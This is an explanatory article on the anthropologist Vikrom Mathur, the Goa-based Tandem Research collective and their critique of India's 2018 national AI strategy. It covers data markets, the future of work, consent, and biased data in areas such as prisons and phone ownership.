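# Vikrom Mathur and Tandem Research on AI and society in India

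## Vikrom Mathur, Tandem Research and India's first AI strategy

Vikrom Mathur is an anthropologist of science and technology who works in Goa, India. He and the social scientist Urvashi Aneja founded Tandem Research, a research collective that began studying the social effects of artificial intelligence in 2017, when India had no national AI policy. He left in July 2021 to found Transitions Research, also in Goa, and has since written about AI and adapting to the effects of climate change. He has published a few texts on AI, nearly all with co-authors. Some of them respond to the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 discussion paper from NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank.

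### Career

Mathur trained as an engineer before turning to anthropology. His biography on the Stockholm Environment Institute's website lists a bachelor's degree in chemical and environmental engineering from McGill University in Canada and a master's from the Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden. He worked for the institute from 1997 to 2012. He managed its Asia office for part of that time, according to his profile on The Org, a site that compiles company directories.

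His Oxford doctorate falls in the same years. *Vikrom Mathur*, his profile page at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank, dates it to 2011 and places it at the university's Institute for Science, Society and Innovation. The Org gives its subject as adaptation to climate change. None of these profiles gives the thesis title, so it is hard to tell how much of his later thinking about technology was already in it. The Org lists him as a fellow at ORF since November 2014. His work there had little to do with AI; ORF describes research on India's economic diplomacy and its development cooperation with African and neighbouring countries.

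The profiles give different fields for Mathur's master's degree. SEI lists urban and regional planning, ORF lists regional planning, and The Org lists environmental engineering and sustainable infrastructure. The degree was probably in planning, since Mathur held posts at both SEI and ORF.

SEI describes Mathur's research as a study of how people and societies choose under "normative and scientific uncertainty" in climate change, emerging technologies and human settlements. Scientific uncertainty is doubt about what will happen, and normative uncertainty is doubt or disagreement about what ought to happen. More research helps when only the facts are in doubt, and people who agree on the facts but want different things can bargain or vote. When both are in doubt, it no longer works for scientists to establish the facts first and politicians to choose afterwards, because deciding which facts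 are worth establishing already depends on what people value.

Climate change in a coastal city is a case of this kind. *Human Face of Climate Change* (Mathur, Mogha and Sanchez, 2019), a Tandem Research report on Agra, Delhi and Panaji, covers informal settlements on the Yamuna riverbed in Agra, and rising seas and coastal livelihoods in Panaji, the capital of Goa. Engineers can estimate, within some margin, how far the sea will rise at Panaji. Whether a fishing family should move inland, and who should pay for the move, is a different sort of question, and the city may have to answer it before the estimates become more precise.

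### The founding and division of Tandem Research

The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES), a German political foundation, worked with Tandem Research on a series of policy workshops about AI in Indian health, education, agriculture and cities. FES's *AI for All* (2019) describes Tandem as an interdisciplinary collective working "at the interface of technology, society, and sustainability". Tandem ran several initiatives at the same time, including one on AI and society and another on future cities, which the climate report was part of. It also convened the Technology Foresight Group, a panel of officials, engineers, lawyers, activists and researchers.

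Aneja and Mathur were both founding directors. The biographical notes in the FES edition list Aneja's interests as the governance and sociology of emerging technology, humanitarian and development partnerships among southern countries, and global civil society. They list Mathur's as the governance of emerging technologies and the social and cultural side of technological transitions.

Tandem Research's founding year is uncertain. The Org lists Mathur as founding director from April 2016, while Aneja dates her own time as founder and director from 2017. Both may be right if one founder started before the other, or if the collective existed on paper for some months before it did any work, but no evidence supports either explanation.

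Mathur started Transitions Research in July 2021, and in the same year Aneja set up Digital Futures Lab, a research network on technology and society in the global south. Neither founder's public biography says why they parted. Their subjects split roughly by interest, with Aneja keeping AI ethics, the governance of large technology platforms and the conditions of gig workers, and Mathur keeping cities and climate, with technology as one strand.

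At least one project carried over, an urban living lab in Panaji (also spelled Panjim). Such labs try out new technical and social arrangements in real neighbourhoods, with residents taking part. The consultancy Oxford Policy Management set up the lab with Tandem Research and The Energy and Resources Institute, according to its project page, *Addressing India’s urban planning challenges*. The Danish government paid for it, and the project is dated December 2019 to December 2021, a period that spans the split. SEI says Mathur set up the lab as director of Transitions Research, so he evidently stayed with the work after Tandem. His new organisation also arranged guided walks on which residents imagined a Panaji with net-zero emissions, according to Citizen Matters' *Walk through Panaji brings up memories and vision for city*.

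### What NITI Aayog proposed in 2018

In the 2018–19 budget speech, the finance minister gave NITI Aayog the task of establishing a national programme on AI. NITI Aayog published its paper on 4 June 2018, according to *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the digital-rights group SFLC.in. Although the paper was titled a strategy, it was meant for discussion. Amitabh Kant, the chief executive of NITI Aayog, wrote in the introduction that it deliberately left out execution and cost because those needed wider consultation.

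The slogan was "#AIforAll", and the choice of sectors follows from it. Banks and manufacturers were already adopting AI because it paid. In healthcare and agriculture, NITI Aayog argued, much of the benefit would go to people other than the investor, so private firms would do too little by themselves. It therefore picked five sectors in which it thought the market would not deliver what society needed:

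- healthcare
- agriculture
- education
- smart cities and infrastructure
- smart mobility and transportation

It described India's shortage of healthcare. The country had 0.76 doctors per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization recommends one. Of the more than 67,000 new patients at Tata Memorial Hospital in Mumbai in 2015, over a fifth came from four states in the north and east, travelling more than 1,800 kilometres on average for cancer treatment. It argued that software that helps with diagnosis could reach places that specialists do not.

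NITI Aayog also wanted India to become an AI "garage" for the developing world. It reasoned that emerging economies share many problems, so a tool that works in India would need only modest changes to work elsewhere, and solving a problem for India would mean solving it for 40 per cent of the world or more. It gave the hypothetical example of an AI system for diagnosing tuberculosis early, which could be refined in India and then taken to South-East Asia or Africa. Kant conceded that India was some way from producing pioneering AI of its own, and proposed that it instead adapt what others had invented.

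The word "garage" can mean two things here. One is a workshop where Indian engineers build for other poor countries, and NITI Aayog did expect Indian IT companies to sell AI services abroad. The other is a place where companies try things out on Indians, which is the meaning that worried Mathur and his co-authors. The document also recommends India as a test-bed and as a "playground" where enterprises from anywhere can develop products.

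NITI Aayog's most detailed proposal was for a National AI Marketplace. Making an AI product involves collecting data, labelling it, training a model and putting the model to use. Few small companies can do all of that, and a handful of large ones hold most of the usable data. These large companies buy more through private deals in which the seller cannot know a fair price. The marketplace would have separate parts for data, data annotation (the human work of labelling and sorting data to train AI systems) and finished models.

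NITI Aayog gives the example of a medical imaging centre that holds valuable scans but employs no AI specialists, so the scans go unused. With a formal market, the centre could obtain its patients' consent, have the scans curated and sell them to an AI company, which could then spend its time on the model. The patients might eventually receive some payment.

NITI Aayog recognised in the strategy that data is hard to sell. A copy is worth as much as the original, so a buyer can resell it and cut out the source. The price also depends on what other data the buyer owns, since health records and school records of the same million people are worth more together than apart. To keep track of ownership, NITI Aayog suggested a decentralised market on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, with the data staying with its holders. Government would write the rules on permissions,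 anonymisation and accuracy and might build a first platform, while private companies would run their own marketplaces. Linking records raises their price but also makes it easier to identify the people in them. In this passage, NITI Aayog treated linking only as a difficulty for pricing.

NITI Aayog also saw annotation as a source of jobs. It expected automation to make many workers redundant and thought that labelling work could absorb a large portion of them.

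NITI Aayog devoted a chapter to risks, covering ethics, privacy and security. It admitted that existing data carries biases, called for a data protection framework with legal backing and proposed ethics councils at the new research centres. It also argued that human officials and judges are biased too, and that an algorithm that weighs more factors than a person can might well be fairer.

Abraham, Hickok and colleagues (2018) called the strategy a welcome step nine days after its publication, in *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, a response from the Centre for Internet and Society. AI Spectrum India's *NITI Aayog’s new AI report projects 600 billion GDP boost by 2035*, an article on a small news site, found little follow-up to the strategy apart from the IndiaAI Mission, which the government launched in 2024.

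The idea of a data market lasted. NITI Aayog's *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025), whose title refers to a "developed India", puts India becoming the "data capital of the world" first among its hoped-for outcomes. Gujarat Samachar's *India on track to become world’s data capital* (2025) reports that NITI Aayog again recommended a marketplace. This one would be certified, use privacy tags and carry only non-personal data, which makes it much narrower than a market in patients' scans.

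### AI as a socio-technical system

Aneja, Mathur and their colleague Abishek Reddy K responded to the 2018 strategy in a paper named after its slogan. In the later edition, FES's *AI for All* (2019), they agreed that NITI Aayog was right to let social goals guide technology. But they thought it had oversold AI and understated the risks, which they found especially worrying alongside the plans for a data marketplace and an AI "garage".

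Their objection rests on the idea of a socio-technical system, which is a technology together with the people, institutions, interests and rules that shape how it is made and used. They cite a 2004 article by the innovation scholar Frank Geels for this idea. On this view, a technology has effects only through the activities of many people, and the system to study includes its production, spread and use.

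The imaginary tuberculosis tool illustrates the idea, because the same code can lead to different outcomes in different situations. Suppose that the software reads chest scans accurately in a Mumbai hospital. Its accuracy elsewhere depends on whose scans the developers trained it on, which depends on which hospitals agreed to sell scans and which patients could get one at all. It also depends on how carefully the annotators worked, which depends on their training and pay. Even an accurate result does little good in a district with no doctor to treat the people it flags. Somebody must also answer for the cases it misses.

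NITI Aayog recommended a different way of thinking, which it called "AI + X", where X is an existing process, such as driving a car or sowing seeds, to which AI is added. It compared AI to electricity, a utility that people can use at will and then hardly notice. In the socio-technical view, adding AI also changes X. If a clinic begins to rely on software for diagnosis, its staff may lose some of their skill, its patients' records become commercially valuable, and the supplier gains influence over how the clinic works.

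NITI Aayog treated AI as more than code, since its marketplace includes prices, consent rules, quality ratings and incentives for hospitals to share data. It saw the concentration of data in a few companies mainly as a market failure, which better prices and information could correct. Aneja, Mathur and Reddy also saw it as a matter of power, because those companies can influence the rules of any such market. Their complaint that the government had "brushed under the carpet" concerns such as equity, privacy and power seems too strong on privacy, since the strategy has a chapter on it and calls for legislation, but it is more accurate on power.

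Calling AI a socio-technical system is not enough for a minister to decide whether to approve a particular AI tool, since railways and vaccines are socio-technical systems too. The concept does provide a list of things to look into before deciding.

### Who wrote what

*AI for All* is the main AI text from the Tandem years with Mathur's name on it, but his share of the work is uncertain. FES lists Aneja, Mathur and Reddy as authors without saying who did what, and Reddy, not Mathur, led Tandem's AI and society initiative. The paper grew out of a workshop in July 2018. Tandem published it that December, and the FES edition followed in August 2019. *AI for All* criticizes the government's AI strategy, drawing on discussions in the Technology Foresight Group, but warns that members disagreed and that the text does not represent a consensus. One member was Arnab Kumar, whom NITI Aayog lists first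 among the contributors to the writing of that strategy.

Mathur is also credited on "AI, Climate Adaptation, and Epistemic Injustice", an essay from the period after Tandem. CASTAC's *Author Archives*, on an anthropology blog about science, technology and computing, lists the essay under his name and identifies him as director of Transitions Research. Aneja and Mathur shared an employer, but the work she has published under her own name on AI ethics, platforms and gig work is not evidence of his views.

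It is harder to tell who wrote the texts that Tandem issued as an organisation. The notes to *AI for All* list Tandem Research as the only author of the 2018 report *Emerging Technologies & The Future of Work in India*, but Mathur may still have contributed. He and two colleagues put their names on the 2019 climate report and still asked readers to cite it as the work of Tandem Research, so a citation to Tandem can omit individual authors. Unless other evidence identifies the writers, the findings on work should be attributed to Tandem as a whole.

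## Foresight meetings and the future of work, 2017–2018

Tandem Research studied the future of work before it took on India's AI strategy. In September 2017 it convened the Technology Foresight Group for the first time, to discuss how new technologies might change jobs in India. Foresight means working out several plausible futures in order to choose among them. Because a scenario describes only what could happen, it can't be checked against the outcome like a forecast of the most likely number of call-centre jobs in India in 2030. A scenario is useful if it gets people to notice a choice while they can still make it.

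### How the group worked

The group discussed jobs at two meetings. At the first, members drew up propositions about how emerging technologies were likely to affect work in India. The second took place on 24 and 25 January 2018 at Tandem's studio in North Goa, with GIZ, the German development agency, as partner. According to the Internet Democracy Project's short notice of the meeting, *Future of Work in India* (2018), the plan was to develop plausible scenarios and identify interventions that could steer India towards the desirable ones.

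Suppose, for example, that the members agree on the proposition that software will take over routine customer calls. They then combine it with an uncertainty, such as whether the government will extend social insurance to gig workers, and write a scenario for each outcome. If former call-centre staff end up destitute without the insurance but get by with it, social insurance is an intervention worth examining.

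The only outside participant on record for the January meeting is Anja Kovacs, who directs the Internet Democracy Project. For the group's July 2018 meeting on AI, FES lists 19 participants, including Aneja, Mathur, Sean Blagsvedt, who founded the job site Babajob, Satish Sangameswaran of Microsoft Research India, and Usha Ramanathan, who works on law and poverty. Some of them may not have attended the meetings about work. FES identifies none of the 19 as a trade unionist, a call-centre worker or a data annotator. If similar people attended the meetings about work, most of the affected workers they discussed were absent.

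A group like this can collect worries and explanations from people who seldom meet, even before there are any statistics, but it cannot establish how many jobs will be lost or how likely a scenario is. Agreement within the group is also weak evidence, since the organisers chose whom to invite. GIZ (2021) later paid for another scenario study in India. Researchers at the JustJobs Network planned to finish a draft report for it before their mid-term workshop, which would at least give participants something written to dispute.

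### Four scenarios

Tandem Research wrote up its scenarios in *Work 2030: Scenarios for India*. Aneja described four of them in an essay for the British Council, applying them to the whole global south. She does not say whether they came from the January meeting.

| Scenario | What happens to work | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Technocracy Rules | Robots and AI remove jobs in many industries; most young people do menial digital tasks, such as sorting data for AI start-ups in rich countries | Extreme inequality, low gig wages, workplace surveillance |
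| Equity First | Governments tax firms that use robots and AI, pay for care work and introduce a four-day week | Slower growth and innovation; entrepreneurs emigrate |
| AI for All | Machines take over dangerous and degrading jobs first; health, education and environmental work expand | Looser privacy rules and a market in citizens' data |
| Fracture | A water crisis and power shortages bring back manual labour; defence and security become the largest employers | Poverty, illegal work, mass surveillance |

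The Fracture scenario has plenty of jobs, so it would rate well if judged on jobs alone. The scenario that shares its name with the government's slogan is the most attractive of the four, but it includes a data marketplace, which NITI Aayog had proposed as a benefit and Aneja listed among the sacrifices. She thought business as usual would lead closest to Technocracy Rules, but she gave no probability.

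### The argument about work

In the section on work in *AI for All*, Aneja, Mathur and Reddy cited Tandem's 2018 report *Emerging Technologies & The Future of Work in India*. The argument below comes from that section, not from the 2018 report itself. As FES printed it, the argument contains four claims:

1. Machine learning will reduce the need for low- and medium-skilled labour and increase demand for higher skills.
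2. Jobs in call centres and shops may become scarcer. Many young people in informal work, which comes without a contract or social security, hope to move into them.
3. India could go from being the world's back office to being its data annotator, in jobs that often pay badly and have poor conditions.
4. Employers will use AI to monitor staff and select recruits, which could harm workers most where jobs are scarce and few people know their rights.

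### Which jobs are most exposed

*Automation, AI and the Future of Work in India* (Hammer and Karmakar, 2021) cites an estimate from Tandem's 2018 report that automation put 640,000 low-skilled service jobs in the IT sector at risk, while IT and business outsourcing would create only 160,000 mid- to high-skilled positions. After reviewing research and statistics on each sector, Hammer and Karmakar reached a less alarming conclusion. They expected automation to stay in niches, because labour is cheap, most manufacturers are small and about 92 per cent of Indian workers are in informal employment. Carmakers, which have more reason to buy robots than a leather workshop does, bought 60 per cent of the industrial robots sold in India.

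Hammer and Karmakar wrote before generative AI spread through offices. Low wages protect clerks from automation less than they protect leather workers, because software doesn't require expensive machinery.

Later evidence counts against the first claim for jobs at the bottom of the skill range. In *India's Jobs in Transition*, Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) matched occupations in the national labour force survey from 2018–19 to 2025 with published indices of AI exposure, which rate how far AI could affect the tasks in a job. Software professionals, numerical clerks and finance professionals were among the most exposed, and construction labourers and cleaners were among the least. The least exposed fifth of occupations increased its share of workers by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. The most exposed fifth gained 0.6 points, and moderately exposed occupations gained little or nothing.

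So low-skilled manual work was the least exposed to AI and grew the most. The weak growth in medium-skilled jobs fits the claim better. But much of the period came before generative AI, and Ahmed and colleagues did not show that AI caused the gap.

In the IT industry, entry-level workers are losing out. For *AI and Jobs*, Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026) surveyed 651 respondents at IT firms in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026, with OpenAI's support. Sixty-five per cent said that AI had reduced their hiring, and 24 per cent said it had increased it. Fifty-five per cent reported a fall in entry-level staff over the previous two years and 25 per cent a fall in mid-level staff, while 82 per cent reported no change at senior level. These are white-collar jobs in one of India's best-paying industries, whereas the 2018 argument concerned low-skilled work.

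Mishra and colleagues rightly stress that slower hiring is not the same as falling employment. The official figures they rely on show the number of workers in computer programming and related activities rising from 3.8 million to 5.2 million over two years, but those figures stop in 2023–24.

*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026) supports the finding on hiring with data from 13 listed IT services firms over the financial years 2010 to 2025. After 2022, annual net hiring fell from 8.3 to 3.1 per cent at the firms most exposed to large language models, while it held near 7.7 per cent at engineering firms with low exposure. The estimated effect across all the data is too imprecise to rule out zero, though it is larger and statistically significant in the better-quality observations. The sample is small, and the pandemic boom in IT was ending at the same time, which may have affected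 the two kinds of firm differently.

### A way out of informal work

The second claim assumes that call-centre and shop jobs are disappearing and that they used to lift people out of informal work. There is some evidence that call-centre jobs are disappearing. Mishra and colleagues asked respondents which roles AI was phasing out across the industry and sorted about 595 answers by theme. Data entry and clerical work came up 227 times, and customer support and telephone work 60 times. These are impressions from people in the industry and don't measure how many jobs were lost.

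Retail, by contrast, falls under trade and repair, which Ahmed and colleagues list among the service industries with strong job growth. Services as a whole added about 33 million workers between 2018–19 and 2025, but only 58 per cent of them were in wage employment. A new retail worker may therefore be running a family stall rather than working for wages in a shopping centre. Like Aneja, Mathur and Reddy, Ahmed and colleagues worry about the shortage of medium-skilled jobs because such jobs help people move up. Their totals cannot show whether individual workers moved up, which would require records that follow people from one job to the next.

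Even a job at a formal company may not have offered much security. For *The Future of Work in India*, Chapman, Saran and colleagues (2018) surveyed 774 companies in textiles, banking and finance, logistics and retail. Only 37 per cent gave permanent employees paid annual leave, and 15 per cent gave it to contract workers. The project, run by the World Economic Forum and the Observer Research Foundation, also surveyed more than 5,000 young people (World Economic Forum, 2018). Just 2 per cent considered contract work desirable.

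The claim is plausible as a warning about entry-level office jobs, but it probably overstates how good the way out was before AI, because contract work was already spreading. Hammer and Karmakar report that contract workers' share of employment in organised manufacturing rose from 15.7 per cent in 2000–01 to 26.5 per cent in 2010–11, and that firms hire them partly to weaken unionised staff.

### Data annotation

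NITI Aayog had hoped that annotation would employ workers displaced by automation. Aneja, Mathur and Reddy accepted that the jobs would come but objected to the nature of the work. They called annotation "invisible work", cut off from the products it makes possible. Citing a 2014 source, they also pointed out that Indians were already one of the largest groups of workers on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where companies pay for very small tasks.

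The later labour studies provide little evidence about this claim. Mishra and colleagues asked about 14 named occupations, which did not include annotators. They report a decline in data entry, but that is a different, though related, kind of work, and a firm could easily cut data-entry clerks while buying more annotation. Without figures on how many annotators India has and what they are paid, there is no way to tell whether India has become the world's annotator, or whether the jobs are as bad as the three authors feared.

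The work may also have become more skilled. Nair, Theo and Sen report in *Generative AI and the Future of Work in India* that participants in a 2024 workshop thought building AI systems may require data workers with more specialised knowledge, which could create openings for higher-skilled people. The participants did not measure this. A radiologist who checks a model's reading of a scan is also doing data work, but on very different terms from someone who draws boxes around cars. If the participants are right, annotation will be less help to the displaced clerks whom NITI Aayog wanted it to employ.

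### Monitoring and automated hiring

The reasoning behind the fourth claim is sensible. Workers who dislike being watched can leave only if there are other jobs, and in much of India there are not. But the evidence Aneja, Mathur and Reddy cited for how common monitoring would become was about American firms.

Hammer and Karmakar make a similar point about platform work. They argue that platforms promise flexibility and independence but keep workers under surveillance and control, and that most of these workers have no formal social protection. Their argument relies on earlier research rather than workplace data of their own, and they end by calling for the detailed workplace studies needed to support it.

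The closest recent data come from Mishra and colleagues. Thirty-one per cent of their respondents put human resources among the three business functions that AI affected most, which the researchers connect with recruitment and performance management. Yet the same respondents gave human resource professionals the lowest AI exposure of all 14 occupations. Perhaps they thought that software was changing how firms choose and assess people without yet doing the personnel manager's job. The survey asked firms about AI but did not ask workers whether they had less privacy or a harder time getting hired, so the claim still rests mostly on reasoning about how labour markets work.

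### The case for optimism

Chapman and colleagues published the hopeful view in the same year as Tandem's report on work, and they thank Mathur in their acknowledgements without saying what he contributed. Of the 774 companies they studied, 33 per cent had needed extra workers because of new industrial technology and machinery in the previous five years, and 19 per cent had cut staff. This is useful evidence against the assumption that machines only destroy jobs. But these are percentages of companies, so one large layoff could outweigh many small gains. The findings also have little to do with AI, since only 14 per cent of the companies used even big data.

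In a more recent survey by Mishra and colleagues, respondents reported the strongest growth in demand for the occupations they considered most exposed to AI, such as software developers and statisticians. The researchers conclude that AI mostly helps these workers and does not replace them. However, the same respondents rated both exposure and demand, so enthusiasm for AI could have raised both ratings. For the next two years, 44 per cent expected no major change in their workforce, 28 per cent expected growth and 27 per cent expected cuts.

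Mishra and colleagues base their longer-term argument on history. Steam engines and electricity destroyed particular jobs but made goods cheaper, so people bought more and employment grew. They add that a survey of existing firms misses the start-ups that will do much of the future hiring, and that their conclusions may need revisiting if the use of generative AI expands dramatically.

Before the pandemic, economic growth of 7 per cent in India produced employment growth of under 1 per cent, according to research that Hammer and Karmakar cite. Cheaper software may well bring more customers without creating many more jobs in India.

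The government still expects technology to widen opportunity. The foreword to NITI Aayog's *Roadmap On AI for Inclusive Societal Development* (2025) cites Aadhaar, the national digital identity system, and UPI, the instant payments system, as proof that India can combine innovation with inclusion. Both show that the state can deliver digital services to a great many people, which is different from creating work for them.

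The optimists have been right so far about total employment, but their case is weaker for young people looking for a first job in IT.

### Foresight again, in 2024

Digital Futures Lab, the network that Aneja set up after Tandem, returned to the question in July 2024 with support from FES. Its staff first searched news and academic writing for early signs of change, then brought 18 experts and practitioners together for two days. The participants began with a futures wheel, an exercise in which people put one change at the centre and work outwards to its effects, then to the effects of those effects.

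Nair and colleagues report that the participants thought generative AI could make some workers more employable by helping them learn and communicate, while leaving others further behind. Among the more distant effects, the participants imagined that the spread of generative AI could lower the quality of the data available to train new tools, and that care work might gain in value and social standing as other sectors automated.

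The participants also worked with three fictional stories, one of them about artists who dub films into regional languages and face competition from AI-generated voices. They then drafted policies that included a charter of data rights for creative workers and a framework for universal social protection. *AI for All* had named call-centre and shop workers as the people at risk and had not mentioned performers or designers. Eighteen months after the workshop, Mishra and colleagues asked the IT industry which roles AI was phasing out. Creative production was the fourth most common answer, ahead of customer support.

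## Ten social problems of AI and the case for early public debate, 2018–2021

*AI for All: 10 Social Conundrums for India*, which Aneja, Mathur and Reddy wrote after the July 2018 workshop, is 12 pages long, and only the last two pages set out what India should do. Few AI systems were in wide use in India at the time, so much of the evidence is about other countries or about Indian conditions that existed before AI, such as who owns a phone and who is in prison.

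### Why AI policy is a wicked problem

The paper calls AI policy a "wicked problem", meaning a policy problem with entangled causes, uncertain effects and disputed values, in which each solution creates new problems. This version of the concept comes from the political scientist Brian Head.

Aneja, Mathur and Reddy's best example is welfare. Poor people in India often get their benefits through a local intermediary, who may well exploit them. Software that checks a digital identity can remove the intermediary, but he may also have been the only person who knew which widow was too ill to collect her rations. They point to people who had already lost benefits because they had no authenticated Aadhaar number. Better fingerprint readers would help some of these people, but India would still have to decide how much local discretion to give up in exchange for less corruption.

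This is also why the authors thought NITI Aayog overrated AI. The AI of 2018 found patterns in data and turned them into probabilities, which helps to detect a tumour but does little for a clinic without staff. When NITI Aayog proposed pilot projects, the authors replied that "untested technical fixes will not address the policy failures" in health, farming and schools. Aneja (2019), in *The Problem With India’s ‘AI for All’ Strategy*, cited Manipal Hospitals, which used IBM's Watson to help diagnose and treat cancer. Doctors saw a strong risk of misdiagnosis because IBM had trained it on data from American patients. Aneja doubted that getting more Indians online would solve the data problem, since most people find work and healthcare through informal channels that leave no usable records.

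Parts of AI policy are much less wicked than this. Doctors can find out whether a program misreads Indian scans by testing it on some. The term "wicked" fits better when people disagree about what the program is for.

### The ten conundrums

1. **Competing narratives:** people describe AI as salvation, as a threat, as an arms race or as a tool for development, and each story serves someone's interests.
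2. **Concentrated power:** a few companies hold most of the world's digital data and advise governments that barely understand the technology.
3. **Work:** machines may close off routes out of informal employment.
4. **Identity:** a fixed digital identity makes it harder for people from oppressed groups to leave a caste label behind.
5. **Biased data:** software repeats the gaps and prejudices in the records used to train it.
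6. **Concentrated knowledge:** automated advice can displace what farmers and other practitioners know.
7. **Privacy:** laws based on consent do not suit systems that find unexpected uses for data.
8. **Surveillance:** the state can collect and process far more about its citizens than before.
9. **Governance:** nobody has settled who should answer for an unpredictable system, or how to inspect one.
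10. **Human agency:** AI may change what people want as well as what they do, especially once it merges with biotechnology.

The items on the list overlap a good deal. Power comes up in at least half of them, and privacy and surveillance could easily be a single item.

### "AI for Good"

By 2018 governments and technology companies were presenting AI as a remedy for poor healthcare and schooling. Aneja, Mathur and Reddy thought this story helped hide surveillance and other dangers. It also made anyone who questioned an AI project seem to be standing in the way of development.

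They suggest looking at which problems attract money. They write that more than 200 people in India had died in the previous year while cleaning sewers and latrines by hand, yet hardly anyone was investing in machines to do that work. Such machines would be an obvious early investment if social need determined where the money went.

The sewer example is good evidence about investment but offers little evidence of how anyone treated critics. The paper does not name an official or a company that dismissed an objection as hostile to development. One of the main contributors to NITI Aayog's strategy belonged to the group whose discussions the paper drew on, so NITI Aayog was at least willing to listen.

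Recent work still describes India's AI policy as an effort to widen access to primary healthcare, help smallholder farmers and bring marginalised communities into public discussion (Sharma, 2025). Funding has also grown. Stimson Center's *Samaj, Sarkar, Bazaar* puts the budget of the government's 2024 IndiaAI Mission at 10,371 crore rupees, about $1.25 billion. By mid-2025, researchers and start-ups could rent time on more than 34,000 advanced chips at a subsidised 67 rupees an hour. The subsidy eases the concentration of computing power, which was part of the earlier concern, but it does not give patients or farmers any say over how companies use the chips.

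### Prisons, phones and biased records

The paper sorts the people whom data misrepresents into three groups. The "uncounted" appear in no database. The "unaccounted" appear only partly, often because they are poor and seldom online. The "discounted" are in the records, but companies and officials take no interest in them because they have little money.

Biased police records can do the most direct harm. A police force might use its arrest records to train software that decides where to send patrols. The records show whom officers arrested, which is not the same as who broke the law. If officers have always watched one community closely, the software will send more patrols there, the patrols will make more arrests, and those arrests will be used to train the next version. The authors had in mind communities that officials once labelled born criminals and that the police and the press still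 stereotype.

They correctly report that Muslims, Dalits and tribal people made up 53 per cent of Indian prisoners. The Express Tribune's *Muslims, dalits and tribals make up 53 per cent* (2014) gives the same figure and puts the three groups at about 39 per cent of the population. Official figures given to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, allow a rough check. Of 278,503 prisoners awaiting trial at the end of 2013, 57,936 were Muslims, 59,326 were members of Scheduled Castes (the official term for Dalits) and 31,581 were members of Scheduled Tribes, which also comes to 53 per cent. Because officials record caste and religion separately, the sum counts a Muslim from a Scheduled Tribe twice, but the overlap is probably small.

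A second prison figure is less certain. Citing national crime statistics for 2016, the paper states that in some states that year the Muslim share of prisoners was almost three times the Muslim share of the population. But according to Rajya Sabha's *Data on caste and religion of prisoners* (2020), members of the upper house later asked the government why its prison statistics for 2016 and 2017 had left out caste and religion. The claim may therefore rest on data from another year. Large gaps do exist. In Tamil Nadu, the Muslim share of prisoners was more than double the population share, according to 2023 data reported in The News Minute's *Police and lower courts are failing SCs and Muslims in TN*.

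The News Minute reports that 73 per cent of people in Indian prisons were awaiting trial at the end of 2024. Software that treated imprisonment as a sign of guilt would learn mostly from people whom no court had convicted.

Aneja, Mathur and Reddy are almost certainly wrong that only 14 per cent of women in rural India own a mobile phone. They cite a 2018 survey by the think tank LIRNEasia, and Aneja repeated the number in 2019. Business Insider India reported at the time that 55 per cent of rural people in that survey owned a phone, and that rural women were 52 per cent less likely than rural men to own one. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, those results imply that about 74 per cent of rural men and 36 per cent of rural women owned a phone. The share for women is more than twice the published figure.

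The inequality behind the number was real. LIRNEasia's *AfterAccess* (2019), a later edition based on 5,069 interviews in India, found Indian women 46 per cent less likely than men to own a phone, the widest gap among the countries surveyed. *A Tough Call* (Barboni, Field and colleagues, 2018) put ownership at 33 per cent for Indian women and 67 per cent for men. The other figure, that women are under 30 per cent of India's internet users, is consistent with UNICEF's 29 per cent, reported in Scroll.in's *Women account for less than one-third of internet users in India*.

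Rural women have since gone online faster than they have acquired phones. In the Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation's *Results of Comprehensive Modular Survey* (2025), 57.6 per cent of rural women aged 15 and over had used the internet in the previous three months, but 48.4 per cent owned a phone, compared with 80.7 per cent of rural men. Many of the women must be using someone else's phone. Their searches and payments may then be recorded as a husband's or brother's, which is a different bias from having no data on them at all.

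### Digitally excluded but data-included

A person who never goes online can still appear in government databases, and officials can use AI to make decisions about her. Aneja, Mathur and Reddy call such people "digitally-excluded but data-included". They write that 88 per cent of rural women were not digitally connected, a figure from a 2017 article by Osama Manzar, a campaigner for digital access who was also a member of the Technology Foresight Group.

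India's draft data protection law of 2018 relied on consent. The authors saw several reasons why consent would fail these people:

- Many have had too little schooling to judge what they are agreeing to.
- The organisation asking for the data may not know how it will later use it, so it cannot explain the use to anyone.
- Someone who changes her mind may find that a company cannot remove her data from a trained model.
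- Removing names gives limited protection, since linked records can identify people again.

The hardest case for consent is a woman who refuses to share any data. If her neighbours share theirs, a lender can still infer a good deal about people in her village and use that to set her loan terms. Withholding consent doesn't protect her, because the lender doesn't need to collect anything from her.

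The paper describes three ways to treat personal data. If it is a right, the government needs to protect it, including through rules on what nobody may trade. If it is property, individuals may sell it. Companies prefer this approach, which also fits NITI Aayog's marketplace. Under conditional ownership, people keep a stake in whatever others make from their data. The paper does not choose among the three. Only treating data as a right could do much for the woman who shared nothing, since she has nothing to sell or license.

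India's 2023 data protection act still relies mainly on consent. One alternative is to give communities a say in how their data is used. Social Policy Research Foundation's *Navigating India's AI Governance Framework* (2025) is organised under collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics, the same four headings that Indigenous groups used in their principles for governing data about their peoples. Under such principles, a village could object to a use of its records even if every resident had signed a consent form. But someone would have to decide who speaks for the village, and the people the authors worried about most might not be chosen.

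### Seeds, soil data and the Bayer–Monsanto merger

The German chemical company Bayer bought Monsanto, the American seed producer, in June 2018. Aneja, Mathur and Reddy saw the deal as an attempt to combine data about soils with data about seeds. They imagined the company selling cheap seed and then using AI to advise farmers on what to plant and how. Farmers would come to depend on advice from a company that profits when they follow it, and their knowledge of their own land would count for less.

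According to the paper, the merged company could control as much as 61 per cent of the world's seed and pesticide markets. This misreads the figure. ETC Group's campaign briefing *Merge-Santo* (2016) gives almost 61 per cent as the combined share of commercial seed sales that three merged companies would hold if the Bayer deal and two others went ahead. The African Centre for Biodiversity estimated the share for Bayer and Monsanto alone at almost 30 per cent of commercial seed and almost 25 per cent of farm chemicals.

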